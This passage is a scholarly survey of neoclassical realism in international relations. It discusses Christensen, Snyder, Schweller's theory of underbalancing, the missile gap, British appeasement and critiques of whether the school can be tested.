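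Rose compares Christensen with revisionist historians such as Richard Freeland, who had also connected Truman's foreign policy with anticommunism at home. Christensen gives economic motives a smaller role. In his account, the administration used public anticommunism that it had not created, and kept control of it. That control is hard to accept for 1950, when Senator Joseph McCarthy began in February to accuse the State Department of harbouring communists, and others blamed Acheson for "losing" China. Truman's opponents were now attacking him with the anticommunist language he had used to win votes for his policy in Europe.

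### Mao and Taiwan, 1958

On 23 August 1958 Chinese artillery began heavily shelling Jinmen (Quemoy), a small island the Nationalists still held near the mainland. The United States moved aircraft carriers to the area and escorted the garrison's supply ships. Mao never tried to land troops on the island. In October he suspended the shelling, then resumed it on alternate days.

Mao was launching the Great Leap Forward at the time, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. He wanted peasants to hand over more grain, join huge communes, dig irrigation works and make steel in backyard furnaces. Party leaders were meeting at Beidaihe to endorse the communes when the bombardment started. Mao told his colleagues in this period that international tension was useful because it could mobilise people who would otherwise hang back. The government also organised peasants into militias, which made it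 easier to direct their labour.

Christensen concludes that Mao wanted a crisis more than he wanted the island. Rose summarises both of Christensen's cases as mobilisation against the Soviet Union. That description fits 1958 only loosely, because China was still a Soviet ally, though Mao had come to doubt the alliance and wanted China to become strong enough to do without it.

Mao's remarks on tension are unusually direct evidence of a leader's motives, but he gave other reasons too. American troops had landed in Lebanon in July, and he presented the shelling as support for the Arabs. He may also have wanted to test how far the United States would go for Chiang, or to show Nikita Khrushchev that China would not take orders from Moscow. These motives are compatible with the one Christensen proposes, so we cannot tell from the timing alone how much mobilisation mattered.

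The idea that leaders use unnecessary conflicts to obtain necessary policies has a more serious problem. The Great Leap caused a famine that killed tens of millions and badly weakened the country it was supposed to strengthen. Rose saw in Christensen's book a picture of "far-sighted elites" held back by "penny-pinching publics", but in 1958 the reluctant peasants had better judgement than their leaders. Christensen's model can still explain why Mao wanted a crisis, as long as "necessary" means only that the leader believed in the policy.

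### Coalitions that add up to too much

In Christensen's cases, a leader chooses the extra conflict. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains how a country can end up with a combination of enemies that none of its leaders would have chosen. Snyder studied overexpansion by comparing Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. A state overexpands when it provokes an overwhelming coalition against itself or keeps conquering after the losses exceed the gains.

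Snyder's explanation begins with groups that have narrow interests in expansion, such as an army, a navy or an industry that sells to them. Each group gains a lot from its own programme, while everybody shares the costs. No group is strong enough to govern alone, so they trade support, which political scientists call logrolling.

Suppose three groups each have a programme worth 10 to themselves. Each programme costs each of the three groups 2 and the rest of the country 8. A group would gain 8, the most it could, if only its own programme went ahead. If all three go ahead, each group still gains 4 (10 minus 6), so all three agree to support one another's programmes. The rest of the country loses 24, and the country as a whole loses 12. Now suppose the programmes frighten three foreign powers into forming an alliance, which doubles the costs. Each group then loses 2 from the deal instead of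 gaining 4.

Germany before 1914 is Snyder's clearest case. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russian exporters. The navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The army planned for a rapid offensive against France through Belgium, which made British intervention more likely. A German statesman with full control might have chosen one of these quarrels, but the coalition of these groups ended up with all of them. By 1907 Britain, France and Russia had settled their main colonial disputes with one another.

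Japan's army and navy made a similar bargain. The army was concerned with China and the Soviet Union, while the navy looked south, toward the oil of the Dutch East Indies and a possible war with the United States. A 1936 statement of national policy endorsed both directions, which justified larger budgets for both services. Taliaferro attributed Japan's attack on the United States to its leaders' aversion to loss. Snyder's account helps explain why withdrawing from China was so unattractive in 1941, since the army would have had to give up its share of the bargain.

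The groups also need to persuade everyone else. Snyder described a set of "myths of empire", including the beliefs that conquest brings security, that attackers usually have the advantage, and that threats will make other states submit. These myths help people who want a larger fleet or a new colony. Over time they can cause what Snyder called "blowback", in which the politicians who spread the myths come to believe them, or find that their supporters do and will not allow a retreat.

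Jack Snyder expected the worst overexpansion in what he called cartelised systems, where a few concentrated interests share power, as in imperial Germany and Japan. In a democracy, the voters who pay for expansion can vote out the leaders responsible. A ruling party committee that answers for the whole country also has some reason to consider the total cost. A single dictator might be cautious or reckless, and nobody can stop him if he is reckless.

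Rose lists Snyder among the defensive realists and credits *Myths of Empire* with first distinguishing offensive from defensive realism. Rose says defensive realists turn to domestic causes only to explain "unnatural" aggression, which the international system gives a state no good reason to commit. Snyder fits this description because he thought other states usually resist an expanding power, so the system gives it good reasons to stop. If the state keeps expanding anyway, the cause must be domestic. Christensen's causal chain, by contrast, starts with a change in relative power that leaders are trying to respond to.

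American policy in the late 1940s shows how hard this distinction can be to draw. Snyder attributed the excess to a bargain in which politicians who cared mainly about Europe and politicians who cared mainly about Asia traded support, which produced a commitment to contain communism almost everywhere. Christensen, describing many of the same votes, thought Truman was responding sensibly to Soviet power and had to make political concessions at home to do so. One could test the two accounts by asking what Truman would have done without domestic constraints, and the private doubts about aid to Chiang favour Christensen for 1948.

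Snyder's term "overexpansion" is also easy to apply in hindsight to a policy that ended in disaster. Germany lost the war, but it came close to defeating France in 1914 and did defeat Russia in 1917. A fair test would need an estimate, made before the war, of the losses the policy was likely to bring.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

Politicians and officials can also gain directly from an inflated threat, even when they have no foreign policy strategy to sell. The American "missile gap" is a useful example because the government wrote down its forecasts of Soviet missile numbers and later obtained a good count.

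The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite in October. In November a committee appointed by President Eisenhower and chaired by H. Rowan Gaither warned him that American bombers might soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. It recommended tens of billions of dollars in new spending on missiles and fallout shelters, and its conclusions soon leaked to the press. The intelligence agencies issued their own joint forecasts, called National Intelligence Estimates.

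| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 ready to launch by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Even the last figure was probably too high. Historians generally put the number of operational Soviet ICBMs in 1961 at about four. The United States had several dozen by then, so the gap was in its favour.

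Several people and groups gained from the claim. Democrats could use it to attack a Republican president, a famous general, on his strongest subject. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, pressed the charge for years. John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 campaign for president, which he won by fewer than 120,000 votes out of almost 69 million. The Air Force and its contractors wanted more missiles and bombers. Khrushchev gained too, since he wanted other governments to believe that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

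However, people who gain from an estimate may still believe it. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, and analysts knew roughly what Soviet factories could produce but little about what the government had ordered. Eisenhower doubted the alarming numbers, partly because U-2 spy planes had found no large deployment. But the flights were secret and covered only part of the country, so he could not use them to settle the argument in public. The large drop in the estimates came after satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960.

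The disagreement inside the government is more suspicious. Air Force intelligence usually gave the highest figures for Soviet missiles, while the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave lower ones. Poor information alone would be unlikely to produce errors that matched the services' budget interests so well. AI companies that cite Chinese progress to argue against regulation also benefit if the threat looks large.

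A state may also do too much for psychological reasons. Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that feeling their state is powerful makes people see more threats, because they rely more on gut feelings and prior beliefs. The evidence includes experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and a large analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign policy elites. Pomeroy's argument could explain why people in a very powerful country are sincerely alarmed. It fits the autumn of 1957 less well, because Sputnik had just shaken Americans' confidence in their own power.

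Eisenhower had planned for 19 submarines armed with Polaris missiles, but his successors built 41, each with 16 missiles. By 1967 the United States also had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 54 larger Titan IIs. Polaris submarines and Minutemen in underground silos were hard for an enemy to destroy, so the country had good reason to build some of them whatever the Soviet Union was doing. It is harder to justify building so many. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap, and the build-up still went ahead after the estimate of September 1961 confirmed that he was right. David Halberstam reported in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that White House staff thought about 450 Minutemen would do as well as the 950 McNamara was then requesting. McNamara is said to have answered that 950 was the smallest number he could take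 to Congress without being "murdered".

The Soviet Union was now far behind. This was probably one reason Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, and his successors built ICBMs until they had more than the United States. American leaders had helped create the threat that some of them had wrongly said existed in 1960.

### When do domestic groups matter?

Taliaferro and colleagues describe leaders as players in a two-level game, who have to respond to other states while keeping the support of important people at home. That is true of nearly every government, so we cannot tell from it when the people at home will change the policy. Ripsman (2009), in *Neoclassical realism and domestic interest groups*, offered preliminary answers to this question but did not claim to have a full theory.

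Ripsman argues that domestic groups have more influence on policy when the country is fairly safe, when leaders fear losing an election or being overthrown, and when institutions make the executive seek others' consent rather than insulate it from these groups. A severe and immediate threat leaves leaders few acceptable choices, so domestic groups may affect the timing or presentation of policy but rarely its direction. The most influential groups are those that can remove the leader or block the policy.

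Even among democracies, executives vary a good deal in how insulated they are from domestic pressure. In *Peacemaking by Democracies* (2002), Ripsman compared how Britain, France and the United States approached peace settlements with Germany after the two world wars. He found that some democratic executives could pursue their own policy against strong domestic opposition, so a country's being a democracy is a poor guide to how much public opinion constrains it.

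Truman's position in 1948 meets all of these conditions. The Soviet threat was serious but no attack was imminent, most observers expected him to lose the coming election, and he needed money that only Congress could give him. Eisenhower was in a stronger position during the missile gap because the constitution barred him from a third term and few voters doubted his military judgement. He expanded the missile programmes but resisted much of what his critics wanted. The larger build-up came under Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap.

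Mao's case fits Ripsman's conditions badly. In 1958 he was secure in office, and no legislature or electorate could stop him, so domestic groups should have had little influence. Yet in Christensen's account he still needed a crisis to get what he wanted from the peasants, who could hide grain and work slowly. Ripsman's conditions probably work better for policies that need consent than for policies that need effort from millions of people.

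The severity of a threat is also hard to use as a condition, because domestic groups may have helped decide how severe it appears. In 1960, an American who believed the forecasts would have said that the country was in great danger and that politics should therefore matter less, even though the forecasts were themselves a political issue.

Lobell (2009), in *Threat assessment, the state, and foreign policy*, dealt with this earlier stage by asking who defines a threat. Many realists look at changes in a rival's total power, but Lobell divides that power into parts, such as territory, population, industry, ideology, and land, sea and air forces. Groups at home respond to the parts that affect them. A manufacturer may fear a rival's growing industry, while a banker who has lent money to that industry hopes it will prosper. The foreign policy executive watches the wider balance of power, but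 it needs the support of some of these groups. The state can respond quickly if they see the same danger as the executive, but otherwise its response is likely to be late or badly aimed.

Lobell uses Britain between the world wars as an example. London banks had large loans tied up in Germany after the financial crisis of 1931, and they wanted good economic relations so the Germans could repay them. The Treasury worried that rapid rearmament would damage the country's finances. Ministers who saw Germany as a military danger therefore had trouble building a coalition against it, and the result was closer to underbalancing than to overreaction.

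The same model can explain an excessive response if the growing part of a rival's power alarms several influential groups at once. Britain's naval scare of 1909 is a possible example, though it falls outside Lobell's main case. Germany's fleet worried the Admiralty, the Conservative opposition and much of the press, and it gave shipbuilders and arms manufacturers a reason to expect orders. H. H. Mulliner, the head of one arms company, had been warning the government for years about the expansion of Germany's Krupp works. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger programme in cabinet, later recalled that the Admiralty asked for six new battleships and the economisers offered four, but the government settled on eight. By 1914 the extra ships made up a useful part of Britain's lead over the German fleet, so it is hard to say with much confidence that building them was an overreaction.

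## Why do states fail to answer clear threats?

In 1909 the British government ordered eight battleships, possibly more than the German threat required. When Germany rearmed in the 1930s in open breach of the Treaty of Versailles, British governments did much less in response for several years than they had in 1909. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, argued that failures like the later one are common and called them underbalancing. A government underbalances when it overlooks a dangerous threat, decides not to react to it, or responds in "paltry and imprudent ways".

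Structural realists expect threatened states to balance by arming or finding allies, so they have trouble explaining why some fail to. Stangler's (2012) review of *Unanswered Threats* notes that Schweller treats balancing as a political act. Politicians have to agree on it, persuade others to pay for it and survive the consequences at home.

### What counts as underbalancing?

By Schweller's definition, a state underbalances when it fails to balance, or balances inefficiently, against a "dangerous and unappeasable aggressor", meaning one that no acceptable concession would satisfy. The state's own efforts must also be essential to deter or defeat that aggressor. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours in April 1940, but it did not underbalance by this definition, because no Danish effort could have stopped the German army.

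"Inefficiently" could cover a state that spends heavily but starts too late, or one that buys aircraft when it also needs an army.

Several other policies can look like underbalancing. Schweller uses "nonbalancing" for choices such as passing the buck, relying on diplomacy or keeping one's distance, and these can be sensible. The last column below applies his definition to each policy.

| Policy | What the state does | When it amounts to underbalancing |
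|---|---|---|
| Buck-passing | Leaves other states to bear the cost of stopping an aggressor | The others cannot stop the aggressor without its help |
| Appeasement | Makes sustained, one-sided concessions to avoid war, at least for a while | The aggressor will not be satisfied, and the state neglects its defences in the meantime |
| Bandwagoning | Joins the threatening side, for safety or a share of the gains | The new partner endangers it too, and resistance could have worked with its help |
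| Overbalancing | Arms or forms alliances against a state it wrongly takes for an aggressor | Never, since this is the opposite mistake |

A government has to judge whether a rival can be appeased before anyone can know for certain. Schweller sorts rising powers by how much risk they accept and by whether they want limited changes or, if they are revolutionary, a new international order. A government that underestimates a revolutionary power gives it time to grow. But always arming more would not solve the problem, because treating a power with limited aims as revolutionary may provoke it into seeking a new order.

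### Willingness and ability

*Unanswered Threats*, Schweller's 2006 book that grew out of the article, traces underbalancing to four domestic factors. Elite consensus and elite cohesion mainly affect whether a state is willing to balance. Social cohesion and the vulnerability of the government or regime affect whether it can extract the resources to do so.

Elite consensus is agreement among leaders that a threat exists, and on how serious it is and what to do about it. Leaders may agree on the danger but not the response. For example, American politicians in 2026 can agree that China is a rival in AI and still want different policies.

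Elite cohesion is the degree to which the political leadership is free of lasting internal divisions. These divisions can follow party, religion, ideology or culture, or separate government departments with different interests to protect. Unlike consensus, which concerns a particular threat, cohesion concerns how leaders get on with one another whatever the issue. Divided leaders may use a foreign threat to win office, rank the country's enemies differently or disagree about which allies to seek. In the worst case, some collaborate with the enemy.

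Social cohesion is the extent to which people feel that they belong together and accept the country's institutions. Schweller expects well-integrated societies to balance against threats and fragmented ones to do too little. A foreign threat can bring people together, but the sociologist Lewis Coser argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that it does so only if they already have some solidarity. Otherwise the conflict may drive them further apart.

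Vulnerability can mean that leaders might lose office or that the whole political system might fall. A British cabinet could lose an election in the 1930s without endangering parliamentary government, while a royalist victory in France in the 1870s might have ended the republic. A government that people consider illegitimate has more trouble raising taxes and troops because people are less willing to obey it. Its leaders may also fear the army they would have to enlarge.

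Zakaria had already described a state that lacked the institutions to turn its wealth into power. Schweller adds a political reason for the same weakness. A government may have tax offices and recruiting stations but be afraid to use them. The Qing court, for example, feared tax revolts, although the dynasty's institutions were also weak.

### How the filters combine

Schweller combines the filters into five causal schemes, which are chains of causes that end in underbalancing. One of them joins social fragmentation to regime vulnerability in a state that might break up, and Schweller applies it to Brazil and Argentina in the 1860s. In outline, it works like this:

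1. Regions, classes or ethnic groups feel little loyalty to the state and may fear one another more than any foreign power.
2. Many people therefore doubt the government's right to tax and conscript them.
3. A foreign threat grows, and the government needs more money and soldiers to meet it.
4. Leaders worry that new taxes will set off a revolt, or that newly armed groups will turn on the government or on each other.
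5. They arm too little or too late, and may avoid warning the public about the danger at all.

Underbalancing could happen even if everyone in the government fully understood the foreign threat. This weakens Schweller's case for calling it a "folly". If serious rearmament really would have caused a civil war, a modest effort may have been the best policy the leaders had.

The willingness filters can produce the same result in a country with ample means. If one faction wants an alliance, another wants concessions, and neither can get its way, the government does a little of each. The threat may also deepen the division if some people dislike their domestic opponents more than the foreign power. In the late 1930s, parts of the French right preferred Hitler to Léon Blum, the Socialist who became prime minister in 1936.

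Leaders can also agree on a mistaken estimate of a threat. Schweller thinks that leaders who badly want to avoid war tend to interpret information in ways that make it seem less likely, and one of his examples is Stalin before the German invasion of June 1941. Stalin had no rival factions to worry about, and his army, which he had enlarged to around five million men, was big enough. But he underestimated the immediate danger and left his troops unprepared.

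### How Schweller's cases line up

The table gives Schweller's reading of his cases, following Stangler and a second review by Herrington (2012), in *Review – Unanswered Threats*.

| Case | Leaders | Society and government | Expected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in the 1930s | Came to agree that Germany was a threat, but split over the response | Voters wanted social spending, and leaders put stability at home first | Underbalancing |
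| France between the wars | Split into three camps over Hitler | Deep class and ideological divisions, short-lived governments | Underbalancing |
| France, 1877–98 | At least six factions | Republicans feared the Church and the royalists | Little balancing |
| France, 1898–1913 | Fewer serious divisions | More secure government, growing economy | More effective balancing |
| Brazil and Argentina before 1865 | Divided | Fragmented societies, vulnerable governments | Underbalancing |
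| Paraguay in 1864 | United under one ruler | Very cohesive | Expansion |

In Schweller's account, British leaders would not risk political stability at home for greater security abroad. They avoided continental alliances, which might have made their domestic policy depend on foreign governments. After the Depression the public resisted higher military spending, so the government strengthened the Royal Air Force and anti-aircraft defences, which could protect Britain from bombers but not stop a German army in Europe. Even after leaders accepted that Germany was dangerous, they split between a more active form of appeasement and Winston Churchill's proposal for an alliance with France and the Soviet Union. Schweller concludes that consensus about a threat is not enough for effective balancing.

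French politicians were even more divided. Optimists thought Hitler was only posturing. Realists thought only the threat of war would stop him. Pessimists agreed that he was dangerous but would have let Germany have Eastern Europe to keep peace in the west. Herrington reports that the prime minister changed 35 times, with another 24 changes of ministry. The resulting policy mixed balancing, buck-passing, bandwagoning and appeasement, and France would not act with Poland against Germany unless Britain joined them.

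However, Blum's Popular Front government, which faced some of the most bitter opposition of the period, adopted a rearmament programme of 14 billion francs in September 1936. Strikes and capital flight made the programme harder to carry out, so social division may have hurt its execution more than its ambition. France also had a much smaller population than Germany and had lost well over a million soldiers in the First World War, so it would have needed British help even if its politicians had been united.

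### France before 1914

The earlier French case is a better test because Schweller compares the same country against the same rival at two times. Between 1877 and 1898 the factions included royalists and republicans, clericals and anticlericals, and supporters and opponents of colonial expansion. Many republicans and anticlericals opposed military spending because they feared a stronger army would help the Church and the royalists regain power. Governments avoided anything that looked expensive or might upset the country. Schweller finds that France therefore had little commitment to balancing against Germany, even while Bismarck was building alliances that isolated it.

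After 1898 the Church and the royalists lost most of their political influence, so republicans had less reason to fear a larger army. Colonial expansion slowed and the economy grew rapidly. The government could now extract more resources without endangering itself, and Schweller thinks it balanced more prudently as a result.

The broad change is plausible, but some important dates don't fit. France signed a military convention with Russia in 1892 and completed the alliance by early 1894, when Schweller considers France too divided to balance effectively. Germany's decision to let its own treaty with Russia lapse in 1890 explains the timing better, because it gave France a chance to win an ally that Bismarck had kept from it. In 1905, during the supposedly more effective period, France reduced military service from three years to two, and restored the third year only in 1913. The Dreyfus affair,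 about a Jewish officer whom the army had wrongly convicted of spying, was also at its most bitter in 1898 and 1899.

Schweller could reply that a divided government can sign an alliance more easily than it can raise an army, since an alliance needs no immediate taxes or conscripts. If that is right, social fragmentation and weak government should reduce arms more than alliances. That claim would be more precise than a general prediction of underbalancing, and historians could check it in other countries. But France's cut in military service would still count against it, because the cut came just when the government should have found conscription easier.

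### Paraguay, and cohesion without a threat

The War of the Triple Alliance began in late 1864, when Paraguay, under Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil after Brazilian troops entered Uruguay. López invaded Argentina the next year. Schweller describes Paraguay as unusually cohesive and its two large neighbours as divided. Buenos Aires and the other Argentine provinces had been in conflict for much of 1852–61, and Brazilian landowners had reason to be wary of arming a population that included more than a million slaves. At the start of the war, the combined armies of Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay could not match Paraguay's.

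The invasion of Argentina led these three countries to form an alliance in May 1865, and by 1870 they had completely defeated Paraguay. Schweller attributes the outcome partly to López's mistaken belief that Argentina was as divided as a few years earlier, and partly to poor diplomacy and generalship. Relative power also explains much of the outcome, since Brazil alone had roughly twenty times as many people as Paraguay and could lose the early campaigns and still win a long war.

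Herrington thinks Schweller has this case somewhat backwards, because Paraguay was trying to expand rather than balance, so the theory applies mainly to its neighbours. Stangler also finds that the causal scheme fits the war imperfectly. It is also uncertain whether Brazil and Argentina faced a clear threat before November 1864. Paraguay was well armed, but Brazil had sent troops into Uruguay first. Unless Brazilian and Argentine leaders could already see that López was dangerous and could not be appeased, their small armies do not meet Schweller's definition of underbalancing.

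Paraguay also illustrates a corollary of his argument, that a cohesive state facing no threat may expand. The united leadership and loyal population that let a state mobilise against an enemy can also support conquest when there is no enemy. Zakaria similarly linked state power to expansion in the United States. Paraguay is an imperfect example because López saw Brazil's intervention in Uruguay as a danger to small states and wanted to keep a buffer between himself and his neighbours. He also made the decisions alone, so Paraguay's apparent cohesion may just reflect that nobody could stop him.

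In his last chapter, Schweller calls the fascist state the best example of a state built to mobilise its people. Stangler finds this an odd choice, though he does not think Schweller is advocating fascism. Fascist states also had a mixed record of mobilising for war. Fascist Italy devoted at most about a quarter of its national income to the Second World War, while democratic Britain devoted more than half. A dictatorship may look united because it punishes disagreement, yet still be unable to get much out of its economy.

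### Was appeasement a way to buy time?

The strongest challenge concerns the British case. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, define appeasement as a strategy of sustained, asymmetrical concessions meant to avoid war, at least in the short term. A government may appease a rival to settle the rival's grievances for good, to calm a lesser enemy so that it can concentrate on a greater one, or to delay a war until it has more arms or allies. Ripsman and Levy think Britain was mainly trying to delay war. They argue that British leaders understood the Nazi danger and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. These leaders believed the balance of power had already turned in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis of 1936, when German troops entered a zone the peace treaty had closed to them, and they expected British rearmament to reverse this by the end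 of the decade.

If so, Neville Chamberlain's concessions were part of an effort to balance. British defence spending rose from about £100 million in 1932–33 to nearly £400 million in 1938–39. The National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville* argues that war with any one of Germany, Italy or Japan would have tempted the other two to seize British territory. According to HistoryNet, the chiefs of staff insisted that Britain could not successfully fight all three at once, and they supported Chamberlain's diplomacy while the country rearmed.

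Chamberlain's own behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to buy time. In September 1938 he agreed at Munich to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Bouverie (2019), in an interview about his book on appeasement, said that Chamberlain then refused to speed up rearmament, even though Lord Halifax, his foreign secretary, and other ministers urged him to. A prime minister who was buying time should have rearmed as fast as he could. According to an article on History News Network, Chamberlain also got Hitler to sign a declaration that their countries would never go to war again, and saw it as the start of a lasting relationship of trust. That sounds more like an attempt to settle grievances. Still, the cabinet approved more fighters in November 1938, so Bouverie's point applies better to Chamberlain's wishes than to everything his government did.

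Ripsman and Levy treat the British leadership largely as a group with a common strategy. But the chiefs of staff and Chamberlain could have supported the same concessions for different reasons, the chiefs to buy time and Chamberlain in the hope of a lasting peace. That would fit Schweller's doubt that states usually act like a single person with a single plan. Barros, Imlay and Resnick also disagreed with Ripsman and Levy's article, in *Correspondence* (2009), an exchange in the journal that had published it.

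Even a deliberate delay could be underbalancing if Britain used the time badly. In 1934, a committee of senior officials identified Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy." Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, cut the committee's proposed army spending roughly in half and gave priority to the air force. Britain did not commit to sending a large army to the continent until early 1939. In the year after Munich, Britain gained many more modern fighters and a better radar network, but Germany gained Czechoslovakia's weapons and arms factories and no longer had the Czechoslovak army as a possible opponent.

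Domestic politics can also lead a rational leader to appease. Trubowitz and Harris (2014) argue in *When states appease* that Chamberlain wanted to reduce the risk of German expansion but had strong party and electoral reasons to spend money at home. Appeasement was his way of reconciling the two. This account supports Schweller's claim that domestic politics shaped British policy, but it doesn't require a paralysing split among elites, only a leader calculating his interests.

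Much of the disagreement may come from looking at different years. The British leaders Ripsman and Levy describe faced an unfavourable balance of power from 1936 onwards, and even a more united government might well have tried to delay a confrontation. But Britain had been stronger than Germany when Hitler took power in 1933, and its leaders recognised the danger by 1934. Schweller's argument is most useful for the next two years, when Britain let that advantage go and its leaders had more to fear from voters than from the German air force.

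### Can the theory be wrong?

Schweller's filters, such as government vulnerability, are hard to score. Stanley Baldwin, then prime minister, told the House of Commons in November 1936 that if he had campaigned for rearmament a few years earlier, nothing would have made losing the election more certain. His remark suggests that the government felt vulnerable, yet it had won 554 of the 615 seats in 1931 and another large majority in 1935. One researcher could score the government as vulnerable because of Baldwin's remark, and another could score it as secure because of its majorities. They would then draw different predictions from Schweller's theory.

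The number of filters makes this worse. If we score each of the four as either favourable or unfavourable to balancing, 15 of the 16 possible combinations contain at least one reason to underbalance. Almost every country has some disagreement among its leaders or some unhappy social group, so a historian who already knows that a state did too little will nearly always find a cause. Schweller could say that one weakness need not be enough, but he would need a rule for which weaknesses are enough. Neoclassical realism as a whole has a similar problem.

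Stangler mainly objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose with hindsight. Schweller admits that a rival's intentions are hard to infer from its behaviour at the time, but still offers his framework as a tool for analysing events as they happen. Stangler also finds Schweller's judgements inconsistent. Schweller denies that Chamberlain's view of Hitler came from misperception or naivety, then accuses Chamberlain of hubris for thinking he knew Hitler's intentions. Schweller also calls biased perception rational, but on the same page calls Germany's fear of a British preventive naval attack irrational.

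A fairer test would include divided states that balanced anyway. The United States in 1940 and 1941 is one candidate. Americans argued fiercely about whether to help Britain, and in August 1941 the House of Representatives extended conscripts' terms of service by only 203 votes to 202. But Congress had already approved a huge expansion of the navy, the country's first peacetime draft and the Lend-Lease programme of aid to Germany's enemies. Americans disagreed much less about defending their own hemisphere than about entering the war, so Schweller could reply that the consensus his theory requires existed. To make that reply convincing, he would have to judge American opinion by what leaders and voters said before France fell in June 1940, when Congress had not yet approved any of these measures.

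## Is neoclassical realism a testable theory?

Schweller's filters are hard to score without knowing the outcome, which is part of a wider complaint that neoclassical realists can choose from so many domestic causes that hardly any evidence could count against them. In *Forum*, a collection of short essays by members of the school, Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues (2020) list works that use causes as varied as regime type, state capacity, public opinion, media pressure, culture, identity and leaders' beliefs. *Neoclassical Realism and the Domestic Level*, a critical review of this "parade" of variables, recommends giving priority to those closest to realist ideas. No single case could refute all of these works, so scholars can only test particular theories within the school. But some critics object to the way the school combines domestic and international causes.

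### Have its members given up realism?

A year after Rose named the school, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) asked in the title of an article, *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* They argued that a family of theories needs core assumptions that do not contradict each other and that set it apart from its rivals. For realism they proposed three:

1. States are rational, unitary actors in anarchy.
2. Their underlying goals are fixed and conflict with one another.
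3. The results of their bargaining depend on material resources, which determine how cheaply each can threaten or reward the others.

Nearly all theorists of international relations accept the first assumption, so only the other two distinguish realism from other theories. Legro and Moravcsik thought neoclassical realists had dropped both.

As Legro and Moravcsik describe realism, states in similar strategic situations extract a similar share of their societies' resources. Zakaria's argument depends on such states extracting different shares. Legro and Moravcsik objected that he explained the differences by technology, party politics, culture and race, among other things, without a general theory of when state power rises. They also thought he was borrowing from liberalism, which in this field means theories that start from what groups in a society want and how institutions represent them.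 When Zakaria shows the Senate restraining a president, his argument is close to that of liberals who explain peace between democracies by legislatures' control over the executive.

In *Deadly Imbalances*, Schweller wrote that compatible political goals matter more for alliances than imbalances of power do. He attributed Germany's return as a leading power in the 1930s largely to Hitler's aims. Legro and Moravcsik replied that realists had always argued the reverse, that power shapes behaviour whatever states want. They made a similar complaint about Wohlforth, who explained Soviet policy partly by a lasting belief that other states side with the strong. If such beliefs stay fixed while power changes, then much of the explanation rests on beliefs rather than power.

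Much of this is an argument about classification. Legro and Moravcsik admired the research but thought it was mislabeled as realist and actually supported liberal theories and theories of collective belief. A historian can accept that a weak federal government delayed American expansion without deciding which school that explanation belongs to.

Their complaint about method matters more for testing. Realists commonly explain as much as they can by power, then use domestic causes to explain the rest, the "residual variance". Suppose a rival doubles its navy just as a party with close ties to shipyards takes office, and the new government orders ten battleships. A researcher who starts with the rival's navy will attribute all ten to it, even if the party would have ordered six anyway. Starting with the party creates the opposite bias.

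Legro and Moravcsik proposed a two-step method instead. Researchers would first explain what states want and believe, and then use realist theory, or a theory of international institutions, to explain how states with those aims bargain. The method works best for short episodes. They acknowledged that over longer periods conflict can change what states want, as it did in Meiji Japan.

### Departures from a baseline

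In *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2008), Rathbun argued that any school can use domestic politics and ideas, provided it makes them part of its own argument. A realist, he thought, does this by starting with the ideal policy for a state in a given international position, then using domestic politics and ideas to explain why the state departed from it. The departure should then harm the state, for example by reducing its security or influence. Rathbun agreed with Legro and Moravcsik that it would be a mistake to add domestic causes merely to account for residual variance.

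His version is easier to refute, because it requires evidence both that a departure from the ideal policy had domestic causes and that it harmed the country. But testing it means first working out what the ideal policy was. Waltz's theory implies that Britain should have responded to German rearmament in 1934, but not how many divisions or aircraft it needed. The harm that followed is a poor guide too, since luck can make a reckless policy succeed or a sensible one fail. An overreaction may also do a rich country too little harm for a historian to notice. The United States, for example, could easily afford more missiles than it needed in the 1960s.

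### Does the school contradict itself?

In *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics*, Narizny (2017) argues that the problem is more fundamental. Top-down theories give priority to systemic pressure, while bottom-up theories give priority to what people inside each country want. In his view, neoclassical realists adopt the top-down approach and then admit domestic causes without any principled limit. Some have proposed rules for moving between the two levels, but he considers those rules arbitrary. Waltz described states as "like units" that all perform the same functions, and Narizny infers that they must also share the same basic preferences. On that reading, a realist who lets some states seek security and others conquest contradicts the starting assumption. Narizny concludes that scholars should abandon neoclassical realism, although he thinks realists could still use certain domestic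 factors without it.

Whether there is a contradiction depends on which domestic factor a theorist adds. A theorist can consistently hold that every state puts survival first while leaders differ in their beliefs and in how much of their country's wealth they can use. Friedberg and Zakaria mainly vary beliefs and means. Schweller also varies states' goals, so Narizny's objection is stronger against *Deadly Imbalances* than against *The Weary Titan*.

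*International Security* published three replies in 2018, in which Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues defended different positions. Davide Fiammenghi argued that Narizny had misread Waltz. States are alike in Waltz's sense because each runs its own army, police and schools, whereas individuals specialise as lawyers or soldiers. States can still have different aims. Waltz discussed isolationist countries, and leaders with unlimited ambitions who usually become more moderate in office. This answers the claim about "like units", but leaves open which domestic causes a neoclassical realist may use.

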